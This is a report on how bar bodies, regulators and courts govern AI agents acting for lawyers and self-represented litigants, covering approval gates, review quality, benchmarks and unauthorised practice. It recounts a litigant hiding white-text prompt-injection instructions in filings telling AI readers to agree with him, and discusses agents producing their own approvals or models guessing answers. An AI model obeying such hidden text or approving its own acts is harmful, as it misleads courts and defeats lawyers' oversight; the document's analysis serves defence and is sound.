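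California's limit on communicating with the court applies even to trivial messages. Suppose a judge's assistant emails to ask whether the lawyer is free on 14 January, and the agent checks the calendar and replies "yes". The reply is probably harmless, but the calendar may not show that the main witness will be abroad that week. Asking the lawyer first takes a minute and could avoid the need for a motion to move the hearing once the court has fixed the date.

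It can be difficult to tell legal advice from information. If a client asks when tomorrow's hearing starts, an agent can look up the answer. If the client asks whether they need to attend, the answer depends on the kind of hearing, the judge and what the other side may do. If the agent wrongly says no, the client could lose the case. The client may ask both questions in one conversation, so the firm has to decide in advance when the agent must hand the conversation to a lawyer.

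The limit on client data is broad, because a filing, an email to an expert and an order for formal service all send client information outside the firm. Each step of an agent that runs on a supplier's model does so too, and no person could review all those transfers. The State Bar of California deals separately with information that lawyers put into an AI product. Lawyers must understand how the product uses and protects that information, and they need the client's informed consent if the risks are material. The requirement of human review therefore seems aimed at what the agent sends to other people. Review matters most when an agent can access all the firm's files, because the agent could put a fact from one client's matter into a letter for another client.

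Whether an agent may help with negotiations and depositions depends mainly on what counts as delegation. A lawyer who decides to offer $30,000 and tells the agent to email the offer is still doing the negotiating. If the lawyer tells the agent to "get the best price you can", the agent chooses the offers and decides what to reveal. The Alabama opinion and the Florida proposal clearly forbid only the second arrangement. Similarly, an agent could suggest questions during a deposition if the lawyer decides which ones to ask.

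Oregon takes a more permissive approach to client intake. In February 2026 its bar answered "Yes, qualified" to the question of whether lawyers may use autonomous agents for this work. According to NWSidebar, lawyers must understand how the agent responds to particular prompts and monitor it so that it does not, for example, appear to create a lawyer-client relationship or guarantee a result. They do not have to approve each message. That makes sense for a service meant to answer people when the office is closed, but monitoring may come too late for some messages. If an injured person writes on the last day of the limitation period and the agent replies "we'll take it from here", the person may stop looking for a lawyer, and the claim will have expired by the time someone reads the conversation the next morning.

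A firm could let the agent collect names, dates and documents, but require a lawyer's approval before it accepts a client or quotes a fee. The agent could also alert a lawyer immediately if a deadline seems close. Oregon's opinion does not cover the contract law on quoted fees, and it acknowledges that disclaimers may not remove every risk.

### Approval through a licence or a court order

Regulators and judges can also impose controls on a single firm or lawyer. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. The regulator said the system would need the client's approval before taking any step. The system would not propose case law, because of the risk of fabricated citations, and named solicitors would remain accountable for its work.

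Garfield's clients give the approval, whereas California requires a lawyer to give it. A plumber who is owed £2,000 knows whether the customer has paid, which the firm's solicitors may not know, but is less likely than they are to notice that the claim names the wrong company. The client's approval shows that the client wants the step, but not that the step is legally sound or that a solicitor properly directed and supervised the work, as the Court of Appeal's decision in Mazur requires when unauthorised people carry out litigation tasks.

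A federal judge in Maine left the choice of controls to the lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that Kelly Guagenty of the Justice Law Collaborative had filed AI-generated citations without checking them. On 5 May, Judge Stacey Neumann ordered Guagenty to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" at the firm to prevent similar errors. The order will probably change the firm's practice more than a small fine would, but it is vague. A written reminder, a second reader and a locked filing button could all count as procedures. The locked button, a form of approval gate, would be the easiest to verify because it leaves a record for each filing. The Kansas judge in the Lexos case also made one lawyer describe his firm's checking procedures to the court.

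### The legal force of these texts

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California Supreme Court's letter | Sent in August 2025 | Directs the State Bar and puts no duty on lawyers |
| California guidance | Published | Applies existing rules; not independently binding |
| New York guidelines | Approved by the bar association | Guidance, not a change to the conduct rules |
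| Florida opinion | Awaiting a committee vote | None yet, and advisory if adopted |
| Alabama opinion | Published | Advice on existing rules |
| Oregon opinion | Published | Advice on existing rules |
| Garfield.Law's authorisation | Granted | Concerns one firm |
| Maine order | Issued | Binds one lawyer |

Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) makes the point in the New York row. Florida's earlier opinion on generative AI is also advisory, and RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that it is "not the basis for action by grievance committees".

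This guidance can still count against a lawyer in a disciplinary or malpractice case. If an agent files a motion that no California lawyer has approved, the bar would have to prove a breach of a conduct rule, such as the duty of competence, to discipline the lawyer. Departing from the guidance would not be enough by itself, but the guidance would make it harder for the lawyer to argue that unattended filing was reasonable. In a malpractice case, a client's expert witness could cite it to argue that filing this way was unreasonable. From 1 January 2027, California's new statute against delegating the practice of law to generative AI may also cover some of these filings.

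Florida's signature rule, which is already binding, makes signers represent that they have read the document, but it does not require anyone to approve the act of filing.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, wrote in October that the profession's governing bodies had not addressed whether a lawyer can leave filing to an agent. That is wrong for the United States, where California's guidance already allowed an agent to file only after a lawyer's review and approval. Alabama's checkpoint also covers filing. The authors may have meant only India, since the passage uses the Indian terms "bar council" and "advocate", but it also discusses American court and ethics rules.

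Darapaneni and colleagues scored six AI regulatory regimes from 0 to 3 on how far each governs different parts of an AI system. The average score for actions was 0.8, and they found no regime with a general duty to authorise each action. The scores reflect their own reading of the laws. If that reading is correct, bar bodies in California and Alabama are asking lawyers for a control that general AI regulation does not require.

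### One approval for 200 filings

A firm has 200 complaints ready for a client that collects unpaid gym fees. The complaints differ only in the debtor's name, the amount and the dates. The agent shows the lawyer the template and asks for a single approval.

In California, a lawyer must review each document that goes to the court, and each complaint carries its own signature and certification. A lawyer can approve 200 complaints with one click, but only after reviewing every one. The lawyer can read the template once and then compare the names, amounts and dates in each complaint with the client's records. Alabama's advice might allow a single checkpoint for the whole batch, though a lawyer would still have to verify the facts.

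Checking a sample is a poor way to find rare errors, though it is quicker than checking every complaint. If two of the 200 complaints name people who have already paid, a lawyer who checks 20 at random has about an 81% chance of missing both. Checking all 200 for three minutes each takes ten hours, which is a good reason to have software compare the data first and flag any mismatch. This can speed up the lawyer's review, but in California it does not replace it.

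Identically worded filings can have different effects. If the firm has moved office, a lawyer can safely approve 200 copies of the same change-of-address notice after checking the list of cases. But before approving 200 identical notices of voluntary dismissal, the lawyer has to look at the history of each case, because in federal court the notice normally ends a claim permanently if the plaintiff has already dismissed the same claim once.

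### Standing permission for extension requests

A lawyer tells an agent to request a 14-day extension whenever answers to discovery requests are due within three days and the client's documents have not arrived. The lawyer wants the agent to do this in every case without further approval.

The parties can usually agree on this kind of extension themselves, so the agent only has to email the other side. Nothing goes to the court, so California's limit on filing does not apply, but the limit on sending out client information might. An email saying "Our client has not found the documents yet" reveals something the client may want to keep private and gives the opponent a reason to refuse. A fixed message that states only the case name and the proposed date avoids that problem. In Alabama, the firm could put this task on its written list of what the agent may do alone, although a strict reading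 of the checkpoint would still require review before each email.

If extending a deadline needs the judge's permission, the agent has to file a motion. In California, a lawyer's standing permission is not enough for this, even if the motion is half a page of routine text, because the lawyer has not reviewed that motion. The motion may also give a reason for the delay that was true last month but is false now.

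An agent's standing permission to arrange extensions should name the deadlines it covers. A federal court cannot extend the time for a new-trial motion, even if both sides agree, so an agent that relies on an opponent's agreement could lose the client's chance to file the motion. Agreeing to an opponent's request for an extension gives up time that belongs to the client, so a firm might allow an agent to ask for extensions but require approval before it grants one.

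A lawyer's permission for an agent to act should end when the circumstances change. The State Bar of California expects lawyers to reassess a system when they use it for new legal tasks, and also periodically, because suppliers update their models. If a lawyer gave permission in January after testing one model, and the agent runs on a different model in September, the permission is weaker evidence that the lawyer controls the agent.

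### Clicking "approve" without reading

An agent shows a lawyer a 38-page brief with an "approve" button. The lawyer hasn't read any version of the brief but clicks the button four seconds later, and the agent files the brief.

A lawyer who clicks to approve a filing without reading it has not reviewed it, and California requires both approval and review. In federal court, by clicking, the lawyer certifies a reasonable inquiry that never took place and can no longer argue that the signature did not count because nobody authorised the filing. In Florida, the lawyer has also falsely represented having read the brief.

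*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that New York's Part 161 contains a model rule under which a lawyer's signature certifies a careful review of any AI-assisted filing. If the lawyer signed a brief without that review, the certification would be false even if every citation were correct.

A record showing that a lawyer approved a brief in four seconds does not always prove carelessness, because the lawyer might have spent the morning reading it on paper and used the button only to release it. To show this, the firm needs to know which version the lawyer read and whether the agent changed anything afterwards. The documented checkpoint that Alabama recommends can provide evidence for or against the lawyer, depending on how carefully they reviewed the work.

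### Whether fixed bans will age badly

The main objection to these limits is that AI agents are improving faster than bar bodies can revise their advice. A ban that made sense for the agents of 2026 could outlast the weaknesses that justified it. If an agent becomes more accurate than most lawyers at checking citations and filling in forms, mandatory approval may add delay without catching many errors. Lawyers who see a hundred correct filings in a row may also start approving them automatically.

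The bans could also make legal help harder to afford. Suppose a client is owed $900 and has told the lawyer to accept anything above $700. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would use up the whole claim in three hours of negotiation. An agent might settle it at very little cost. If Florida adopts its proposal and lawyers apply it literally, they could not offer this service, even though the client has approved the range and a court would probably enforce the settlement.

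Supporters of requiring a lawyer's approval can argue that someone must still take responsibility for an agent's acts, even as the software improves. A judge can penalise a lawyer who certifies a false statement but cannot penalise an agent. An agent's general accuracy is also weak evidence that a client wants to file a particular motion on a given day. An agent whose citations are all correct can still misread an ambiguous instruction and dismiss the wrong case.

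The case for requiring a lawyer's approval is strong for filings, since somebody has to certify the paper anyway. It is weaker for small negotiations. The strongest reason for approval there is that acceptance binds the client. That justifies a check before the agent closes a deal on terms the client has not approved, but not a ban on exchanging offers within an agreed range. A narrower rule, such as letting the agent use only facts the lawyer has confirmed, would also address false statements.

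A flexible standard would need fewer revisions. *From Process to Evidence* points out that ABA Formal Opinion 512 takes this approach to checking AI output, requiring verification in proportion to the task. The State Bar of California also says that greater autonomy requires stronger oversight. But a flexible standard gives less help to a lawyer deciding whether an agent may file a motion. A firm can also program "ask before filing" into its software much more easily than "supervise appropriately".

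California's ban is easier to keep up to date because it is in guidance. The bar replaced its November 2023 text in less than three years, and Mohebbi and Brewer needed only the board's approval for the new one. Changing the rules or their comments would have required the state Supreme Court's approval. New York's guidelines also recommend periodic updates. But a text the bar can easily revise has less authority over a lawyer who ignores it.

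Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee wants the Model Rules to include a framework for AI. The committee says AI cannot replace professional legal judgment. A national framework could reduce the differences between states, but each state would still have to adopt it, and removing a mistaken ban would take as long as adopting one. The broad requirement that a lawyer approve binding acts seems suitable for such a framework. Lists of what particular agents may do alone are better left to guidance and firm policies, which lawyers can change as the software improves.

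## What makes human review effective

A lawyer's review of an agent's act protects the client when the lawyer has the time to check the act, the information to check it against, the skill to recognise a mistake and the power to refuse, and when the lawyer sometimes does refuse. A click on "approve" does not show that anyone checked the act.

A lawyer with 60 drafts to approve in 20 minutes has 20 seconds for each, which is too little time to review it properly. A lawyer who reads the agent's summary lacks information, because the summary leaves out whatever the agent overlooked. The supervisor in Cassata, who did not know how to use AI, lacked the skill to supervise its use. An associate who believes that the partner has already decided to file has little power to refuse, even if the software offers a "reject" button.

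Refusal counts are hard to interpret. A lawyer who approves 300 drafts in a row may have an excellent agent or may have stopped checking, and *From Process to Evidence* makes the same point about any high rate of first-time acceptance. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20 of 1,000 drafts. A reviewer who catches 18 of them approves 98.2% of the drafts, and a reviewer who catches ten approves 99%. The approval rates are almost the same, but the second reviewer misses five times as many mistakes. A firm can measure this difference by adding drafts with known errors to the queue, in a form that cannot reach the court, and counting how many each reviewer rejects.

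Filevine's National Law Review article proposes that no agent may email a client, an opponent or a court without a "human release click". Filevine says this protects the firm from being bound by statements the agent had no authority to make. The click stops the agent from acting alone, but a careless click authorises the message and removes that protection. The article sets a better standard for medical chronologies, where every fact must link to its source document so that the lawyer can check it.

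### How often legal agents are wrong

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions about American law. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, which took about four hours each, and listed the elements that a correct answer must contain. The models worked as agents, with web search and a database of court opinions. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every listed element and cited only valid sources. Vals AI's leaderboard for the test, also called *Legal Research Bench*, now includes newer models.

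Harvey, a legal AI company, built a test of longer tasks, such as reading a folder of contracts and writing a report. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* are separate versions of it, each with 120 private tasks. The two versions use different graders and scoring rules, so their results are not comparable.

| Test | Best system | Tasks fully correct | Partial credit |
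|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research, original 13 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% |
| Legal research, leaderboard in August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 90.6% |
| Harvey tasks, Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Harvey tasks, Artificial Analysis, early December 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

These figures go out of date quickly. The best score on Harvey's test rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026).

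Most of the gap between the last two columns arises because small chances of error add up over many requirements. If an agent has a 94.4% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it will meet all 27 requirements of a task only about 21% of the time. The reviewer therefore usually receives a draft with one or two things wrong or missing, which is harder to review than one with many errors.

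In the research test, the models missed at least one of the most important elements on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% of attempts, about one failure in 17, contained every element and failed because of a bad source, so a perfect citation checker would have corrected few of the wrong answers. Questions that required the agent to reconcile several authorities, some of them in conflict, were harder: 20.4% were answered fully correctly, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

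None of this shows that a lawyer would do better. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports on an earlier study in which three legal AI products and ChatGPT matched or beat a group of lawyers on research questions. All these tests end with an answer or a document, so they don't measure how often an agent files the wrong version or emails the wrong person.

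A related test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, measures how often models guess when they cannot answer correctly. It has 6,000 factual questions in six domains and penalises wrong guesses. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The October figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

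The 59% leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not an error rate for legal work. Astra also did much better when given documents, making only 0.06 serious factual errors per task at the same effort setting in the firm's version of Harvey's test. A lawyer who has seen Astra summarise a contract accurately has therefore learned little about how it will perform when asked for a case from memory.

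### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on software security, draws on older human factors research to distinguish two kinds of error that result: people follow bad advice, and they miss problems that the software did not flag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they already had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen can easily add the same kind of effort, for example if approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form.

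Professionals may be less vulnerable to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. In three others of the nine, experts did work that matched their real jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also had experts do work that matched their jobs.

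*Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who use software to assess risk, and finds no sign so far that the judges rely on it too much. In one American study, the software's recommendations had less influence on judges over time. This may not hold for lawyers who review an agent's work, because a judge usually hears from both sides before deciding, while a lawyer who approves an agent's draft may have seen only the draft.

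None of these studies tested lawyers as they approved an agent's filings. The sanctions cases show that some lawyers trust AI too much, but not how many. Still, the experiments suggest some simple precautions. People rely less on a wrong recommendation if they must make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations from the software can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch.

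The size of the remaining risk is unknown. *From Process to Evidence* (July 2026) divides it into how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely somebody is to catch them before they do harm. Studies of legal AI until then had measured only how often particular tools failed at particular times, and their methods differ too much for the results to be compared. Legal Research Bench has since added better figures on frequency, and its weighting of each element is a rough guide to seriousness.

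Nobody has measured how often reviewing lawyers catch an agent's mistakes. Drozdov and colleagues had three lawyers grade the same answers, and even with a checklist, any two of them agreed on only about 83% of the items. A lawyer reviewing a brief has no such checklist. If the agent missed a controlling case, nothing in the brief will show it, so the lawyer has to redo some of the research to find out.

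### Whether a tested tool needs less checking

ABA Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the task and lets a lawyer check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible in principle, since lawyers aren't expected to recheck a calculator's arithmetic, but people disagree about what counts as a reasonable basis.

*From Process to Evidence* gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones. The tasks may differ in ways the lawyer cannot see, so experience with the first may not show how reliable the tool is on the second. A written policy does not ensure that lawyers check the output either. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen (2026), a federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's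 policy required independent verification of AI output.

Small tests are also weak evidence of accuracy. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 summaries with no mistakes. Both figures assume that later documents resemble the tested ones, an assumption that *From Process to Evidence* questions for generated text.

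*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) criticises spot-checks because AI output can start out correct and become false later. The paper models an AI tool drafting a brief on the facts of *Mata v. Avianca*. The simulated tool produced six correct pieces of legal analysis in a row and then an invented case. A lawyer who had checked the opening paragraphs would have relaxed just before the fabrication. The researchers' model is extremely simple, with four types of content and numbers they assigned, so it does not show how often real systems behave this way. Whether or not the model is accurate, a sample of a brief should not come only from its beginning.

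In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, California lawyer Morris (2026) proposes scaling review to the importance of the task, the system's autonomy and access, the reliability of its sources, whether outsiders will act on the result, and the foreseeable consequences of a mistake. He rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output" as standards for all work. He would also have firms limit what the software may do and require "meaningful lawyer approval" before filings and other consequential acts.

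In his argument, he also lists whether an act is reversible, but he leaves this out of the comment he drafted for the rule. "Consequences of error" probably covers it, but a firm that writes its own policy should list reversibility separately.

Scaling review to risk is the better approach for internal work. For a filing, lawyers can use risk only to decide how much to check beyond a minimum, because California's guidance requires a lawyer to review every document and Florida's signature rule requires the signer to read it. A lawyer might read a long brief once and then redo the research on the two points where courts disagree, since agents do worst there. A notice of appeal takes a few minutes to check completely, so a lighter review would save hardly any time.

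### Controls that give an approval force

An instruction such as "always ask before filing" is weak if it exists only in the agent's prompt, because the agent may misread it or lose track of it. A control that operates outside the language model is stronger. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that, in a simulated stock market, automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented crashes that the trading agents otherwise caused or worsened.

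For a law firm, the most important control is to separate permission to draft from permission to submit. The agent can write to the client's folder but has no access to the court's portal. A small conventional program submits drafts only with a valid approval, so the agent can't cause a filing by mistakenly deciding that a draft is ready.

The separation fails if the agent can produce the approval itself. It can do so when a sign-in lasts 30 days or when the authentication app runs in a browser that the agent controls. The firm should require a fresh confirmation for each filing, on a phone or security key that the agent cannot reach. The arrangement must also follow the court's rules on who may use a lawyer's login.

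Software can tie an approval to one exact file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes even a comma, the code will almost certainly change. Just before filing, the submission program calculates the code again and stops if it doesn't match the code of the file the lawyer approved. The signature block has to be in the file before the lawyer reads it, because adding it later will cancel the approval.

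Citation checks should start with a database of court opinions, where conventional software can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation appears in it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested AI checkers on them. *From Process to Evidence* reports that the most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors but flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The checkers were good at finding nonexistent cases but poor at finding misdescribed ones. People who see too many false alarms tend to stop using the tool.

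Logs help a firm prove what happened and notice when review has become a formality. A useful log records which file the lawyer opened, for how long, what changed afterwards, and the reason for any refusal, but it can't prove that the lawyer was paying attention. Filevine recommends keeping the agent's "reasoning log" for important tasks, while Morris opposes a general duty to preserve every prompt. A long record of the agent's work is poor evidence of quality. In tests by Drozdov and colleagues, the most accurate model took about 12 turns per question, while one that took nearly 100 got only 15.5% fully right.

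A recall window is a delay between approval and submission, perhaps an hour, during which any lawyer on the case can cancel. It works for emails and for filings that are well ahead of a deadline. A filing approved at 11:30 p.m. on the last day could miss the deadline because of the delay, so the submission program should shorten or skip it when the deadline is close.

### Hidden instructions in an opponent's paper

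In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group, for hiding instructions to AI systems in court documents. The instructions, typed in tiny white letters on a white background, told any AI system that read the filing to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling by the clerk as an error. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length.

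The judge warned Elliott about concealed text, but he hid text again, including on the morning of the hearing. He said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the hidden instructions had not affected any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt was misconduct. Elliott's case can continue, but he lost his electronic filing privileges. QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that he now has to file on paper, in person, at the clerk's office.

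This kind of prompt injection can work because an agent receives both its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and may not distinguish between them. The judge noted that any incoming document, including a witness statement or an expert's report, could contain a hidden command. A human reviewer would have difficulty noticing the command because it is invisible on the page and may already have influenced the agent's summary. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to inspect filings and discovery material for hidden text. Because of this risk, an agent that reads the other side's papers should not be able to submit or send anything without approval.

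### One notice of appeal, with a wrong draft and an absent lawyer

Suppose three sisters have lost a lawsuit, and the court entered judgment on Friday 4 December 2026. As in the earlier example, they have until the end of Monday 4 January 2027 to appeal. Their firm has a lead lawyer, a second lawyer on the case and a managing partner. It could set up the work like this:

| Date | Step | Who or what does it |
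|---|---|---|
| 7 December | Calculate the deadline from the docket and ask whether the clients want to appeal | Fixed code, then the agent |
| By 9 December | Ask the clients, then enter who is appealing, from which judgment and to which court, before seeing a draft | Lead lawyer |
| 9 December | Draft the notice | Agent |
| 9 December | Compare the draft with the lawyer's entries and the docket | Fixed code |
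| 10 December | Read the notice beside the judgment, then approve or refuse it on a separate device | Lead lawyer |
| One hour after approval | Check the hash, file the notice and confirm that it appears on the docket | Submission program |
| 14 December | Pass any unanswered request to the second lawyer | Escalation rule |
| 21 December | Telephone the managing partner if nobody has answered | Escalation rule |

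Suppose the agent copies the names from an earlier motion that concerned only two of the sisters. The draft looks fine because both names, the judgment and the court are correct, but the third sister could lose her right to appeal. In Torres v. Oakland Scavenger (1988), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court had no power to hear the appeal of a man whose name a secretary had accidentally left off the notice. Under the current rule, a person left off the notice can still appeal, but only if the notice makes their intention to appeal clear.

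Here the lead lawyer has already entered three names, so the comparison flags the draft. The lawyer rejects it and gives the reason. The agent adds the missing name, which creates a new file with a new hash that the lawyer must approve separately. If the lawyer had also forgotten the third sister, the docket would list her as a losing party, and the program would prompt the lawyer about her. If every check failed and the firm filed the notice on 10 December, it would still have 25 days to catch the error and file a corrected notice.

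Next, suppose the lead lawyer falls ill on 7 December and stops responding. On 14 December the request goes to the second lawyer, with the judgment and the calculated deadline. The second lawyer calls the sisters, who want to appeal unless settlement talks succeed by the new year. On 22 December the second lawyer reads the notice and approves that exact file for submission at noon on 4 January, unless a lawyer cancels it first. The agent reminds both lawyers on the morning of 4 January.

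If nobody replies to the reminder, the submission program files the notice. A lawyer has already reviewed the document and decided what should happen to it, so this is different from treating silence as consent. One weakness is that the sisters might settle on 30 December without anyone cancelling the filing, and the firm would then have to withdraw the notice.

The design fails if all three lawyers ignore the agent for four weeks. The notice then stays a draft, and the sisters will need the court's permission to appeal. A firm could prevent this by letting the agent file without approval in an emergency, but it would need a way to judge when filing without approval would do less harm than waiting.

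### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting

A simple rule is to multiply each possible loss by its probability. The expected loss from acting without approval is the probability that the act is wrong or unwanted, times the loss if it is. The expected loss from waiting is the probability that no approval arrives in time, times the loss from missing the deadline. The figures in this table are invented.

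| | Notice of appeal, last afternoon | Settlement offer that expires on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the act is wrong or unwanted | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if the agent acts and should not have | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss from acting | $200 | $4,000 |
| Chance that no lawyer answers in time | 30% | 2% |
| Loss if the deadline passes | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss from waiting | $45,000 | $400 |

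On these figures, the client is better off if the agent files the notice but waits for approval of the settlement. The firm does not need precise probabilities to see this. Even if the notice were certain to be unwanted, filing it would cost only $2,000. Waiting on the settlement is a closer call, because it would be the worse choice if the chance of getting no answer rose above 20%.

The rule measures harm to the client and does not make an unapproved filing lawful. In California the agent would still breach the state bar's guidance, and in federal court the lawyer might have certified a paper without making any inquiry. The client also decides whether to appeal, so an agent should never file an appeal for a client who has not been asked.

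The $45,000 expected loss is more useful as a guide to how much effort the firm should put into getting an answer. If a second lawyer can also approve the notice, and is unavailable 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that nobody answers falls from 30% to 9% and the expected loss falls to $13,500. The saving is smaller if both lawyers are sometimes unavailable for the same reason, such as being on the same flight.

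## Agents used by people without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants ("pro se" in American courts) can use much the same software as a law firm, and the resulting acts are just as binding. If a tenant's agent tells a landlord "I accept $400", the tenant has probably settled for $400. When an approval request goes unanswered, a firm can pass it to a second lawyer, but a self-represented litigant usually has nobody to pass it to.

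### Safeguards with and without a lawyer

A self-represented litigant has no law licence, so no authority can suspend or disbar them for what their agent files. Lawyers' ethics rules do not bind them either, as Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports. The supervision duties in Rules 5.1 and 5.3 do not apply, so nobody has a professional duty to test the agent or limit its permissions.

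A client whose lawyer misses a deadline can sue for malpractice, and an insurer often pays, although most states do not require lawyers to carry insurance. If a litigant has no lawyer and an agent misses the deadline, the litigant can claim only against the software's provider, whose terms of service may limit or exclude liability.

Confidentiality is also less certain for people without a lawyer. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a defendant could not shield his conversations with Claude about his defence from disclosure, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and his own lawyer had not told him to use it. A federal judge in Michigan protected a self-represented worker's ChatGPT records as preparation for her lawsuit. Until higher courts settle the question, a litigant who tells an agent about weaknesses in a claim may be creating evidence for the other side.

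Litigants without a lawyer are still bound by Rule 11's certification when they sign a filing. LaGrone (2026) reported in *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* that Florida's new rule on citations also covers them. Rule 11 is harsher on them than on represented clients in one respect, because courts can fine them for frivolous legal arguments.

Judges are often lenient with people who represent themselves. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, sued his school district without a lawyer and filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000, but the magistrate judge fined him $500 and warned of a more severe sanction next time. Bloomberg Government reports that Brownfield had already spent $1,800 on a certificate course about hallucination and ethical AI.

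*From Process to Evidence* objects that duties to review AI output fall on the people least able to carry them out. It also finds no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Signing makes a litigant responsible for mistakes but may do little to prevent them.

### What counts as unauthorised practice

Unauthorised practice of law means doing work reserved for licensed lawyers without being one. Each state defines the reserved work, and a common test is whether someone applies legal judgment to another person's particular situation. People who act for themselves are exempt, so a tenant who uses an agent in their own case does not break these laws, but the agent's provider might.

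Suppose a landlord refuses to return a $1,200 deposit. The simplest software asks the tenant for names, dates and the amount, and puts each answer in the matching box of a court form. This is usually lawful, because the tenant makes the legal choices. In 1999, however, a federal judge in Texas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases from a user's answers, was unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature responded within months by exempting software that carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court vacated the decision.

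Software that chooses which claim to bring comes much closer to practising law. In re Reynoso (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The site decided where each piece of information belonged, selected the property that the customer could keep and supplied legal citations. The Ninth Circuit held that, under California law, its operator had practised law without a licence. An agent that reads the lease and tells the tenant to sue under a deposit statute instead of for breach of contract does something similar. The Texas exemption might still cover that agent, although the legislators who passed it in 1999 were presumably not thinking of software that gives individual advice.

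Filing a finished document is mostly clerical work, and companies such as InfoTrack do it without a law licence. If a tenant reads the claim and tells the agent to file and serve it, the agent's provider is probably not practising law at that step. If the agent also decides when to sue and how to answer the landlord's motions, it is doing much of a lawyer's job.

The user can be harmed as well as the provider, because a court may treat a document from an unlicensed representative as void. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes Robb v. Smith (1841), in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to recognise a document signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. Illinois courts are now more flexible. In Downtown Disposal v. City of Chicago (2012), the same court held that documents a company's president had filed for the company without a lawyer were not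 automatically void. The case also shows that the exemption for self-representation normally covers only individuals, not companies. A shop owner who has an AI agent defend the shop's company in federal court could lose by default.

Unauthorised practice laws are a poor match for the risks of binding acts. Choosing a claim for a tenant clearly requires legal judgment, but the tenant can ignore the advice. Filing the claim looks clerical, yet it may be impossible to undo. A state that relied only on these laws would therefore restrict an agent's advice more than its actions.

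### DoNotPay and state permission schemes

Regulators can also use consumer law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which offered to produce demand letters and court documents. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. The final order of February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also banned the company from advertising, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer.

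The order concerned false advertising, so it does not settle whether DoNotPay practised law. A provider could sell a bad agent and still comply with a similar order if its claims were modest. But the evidence requirement helps customers, who have little chance of testing a legal product themselves.

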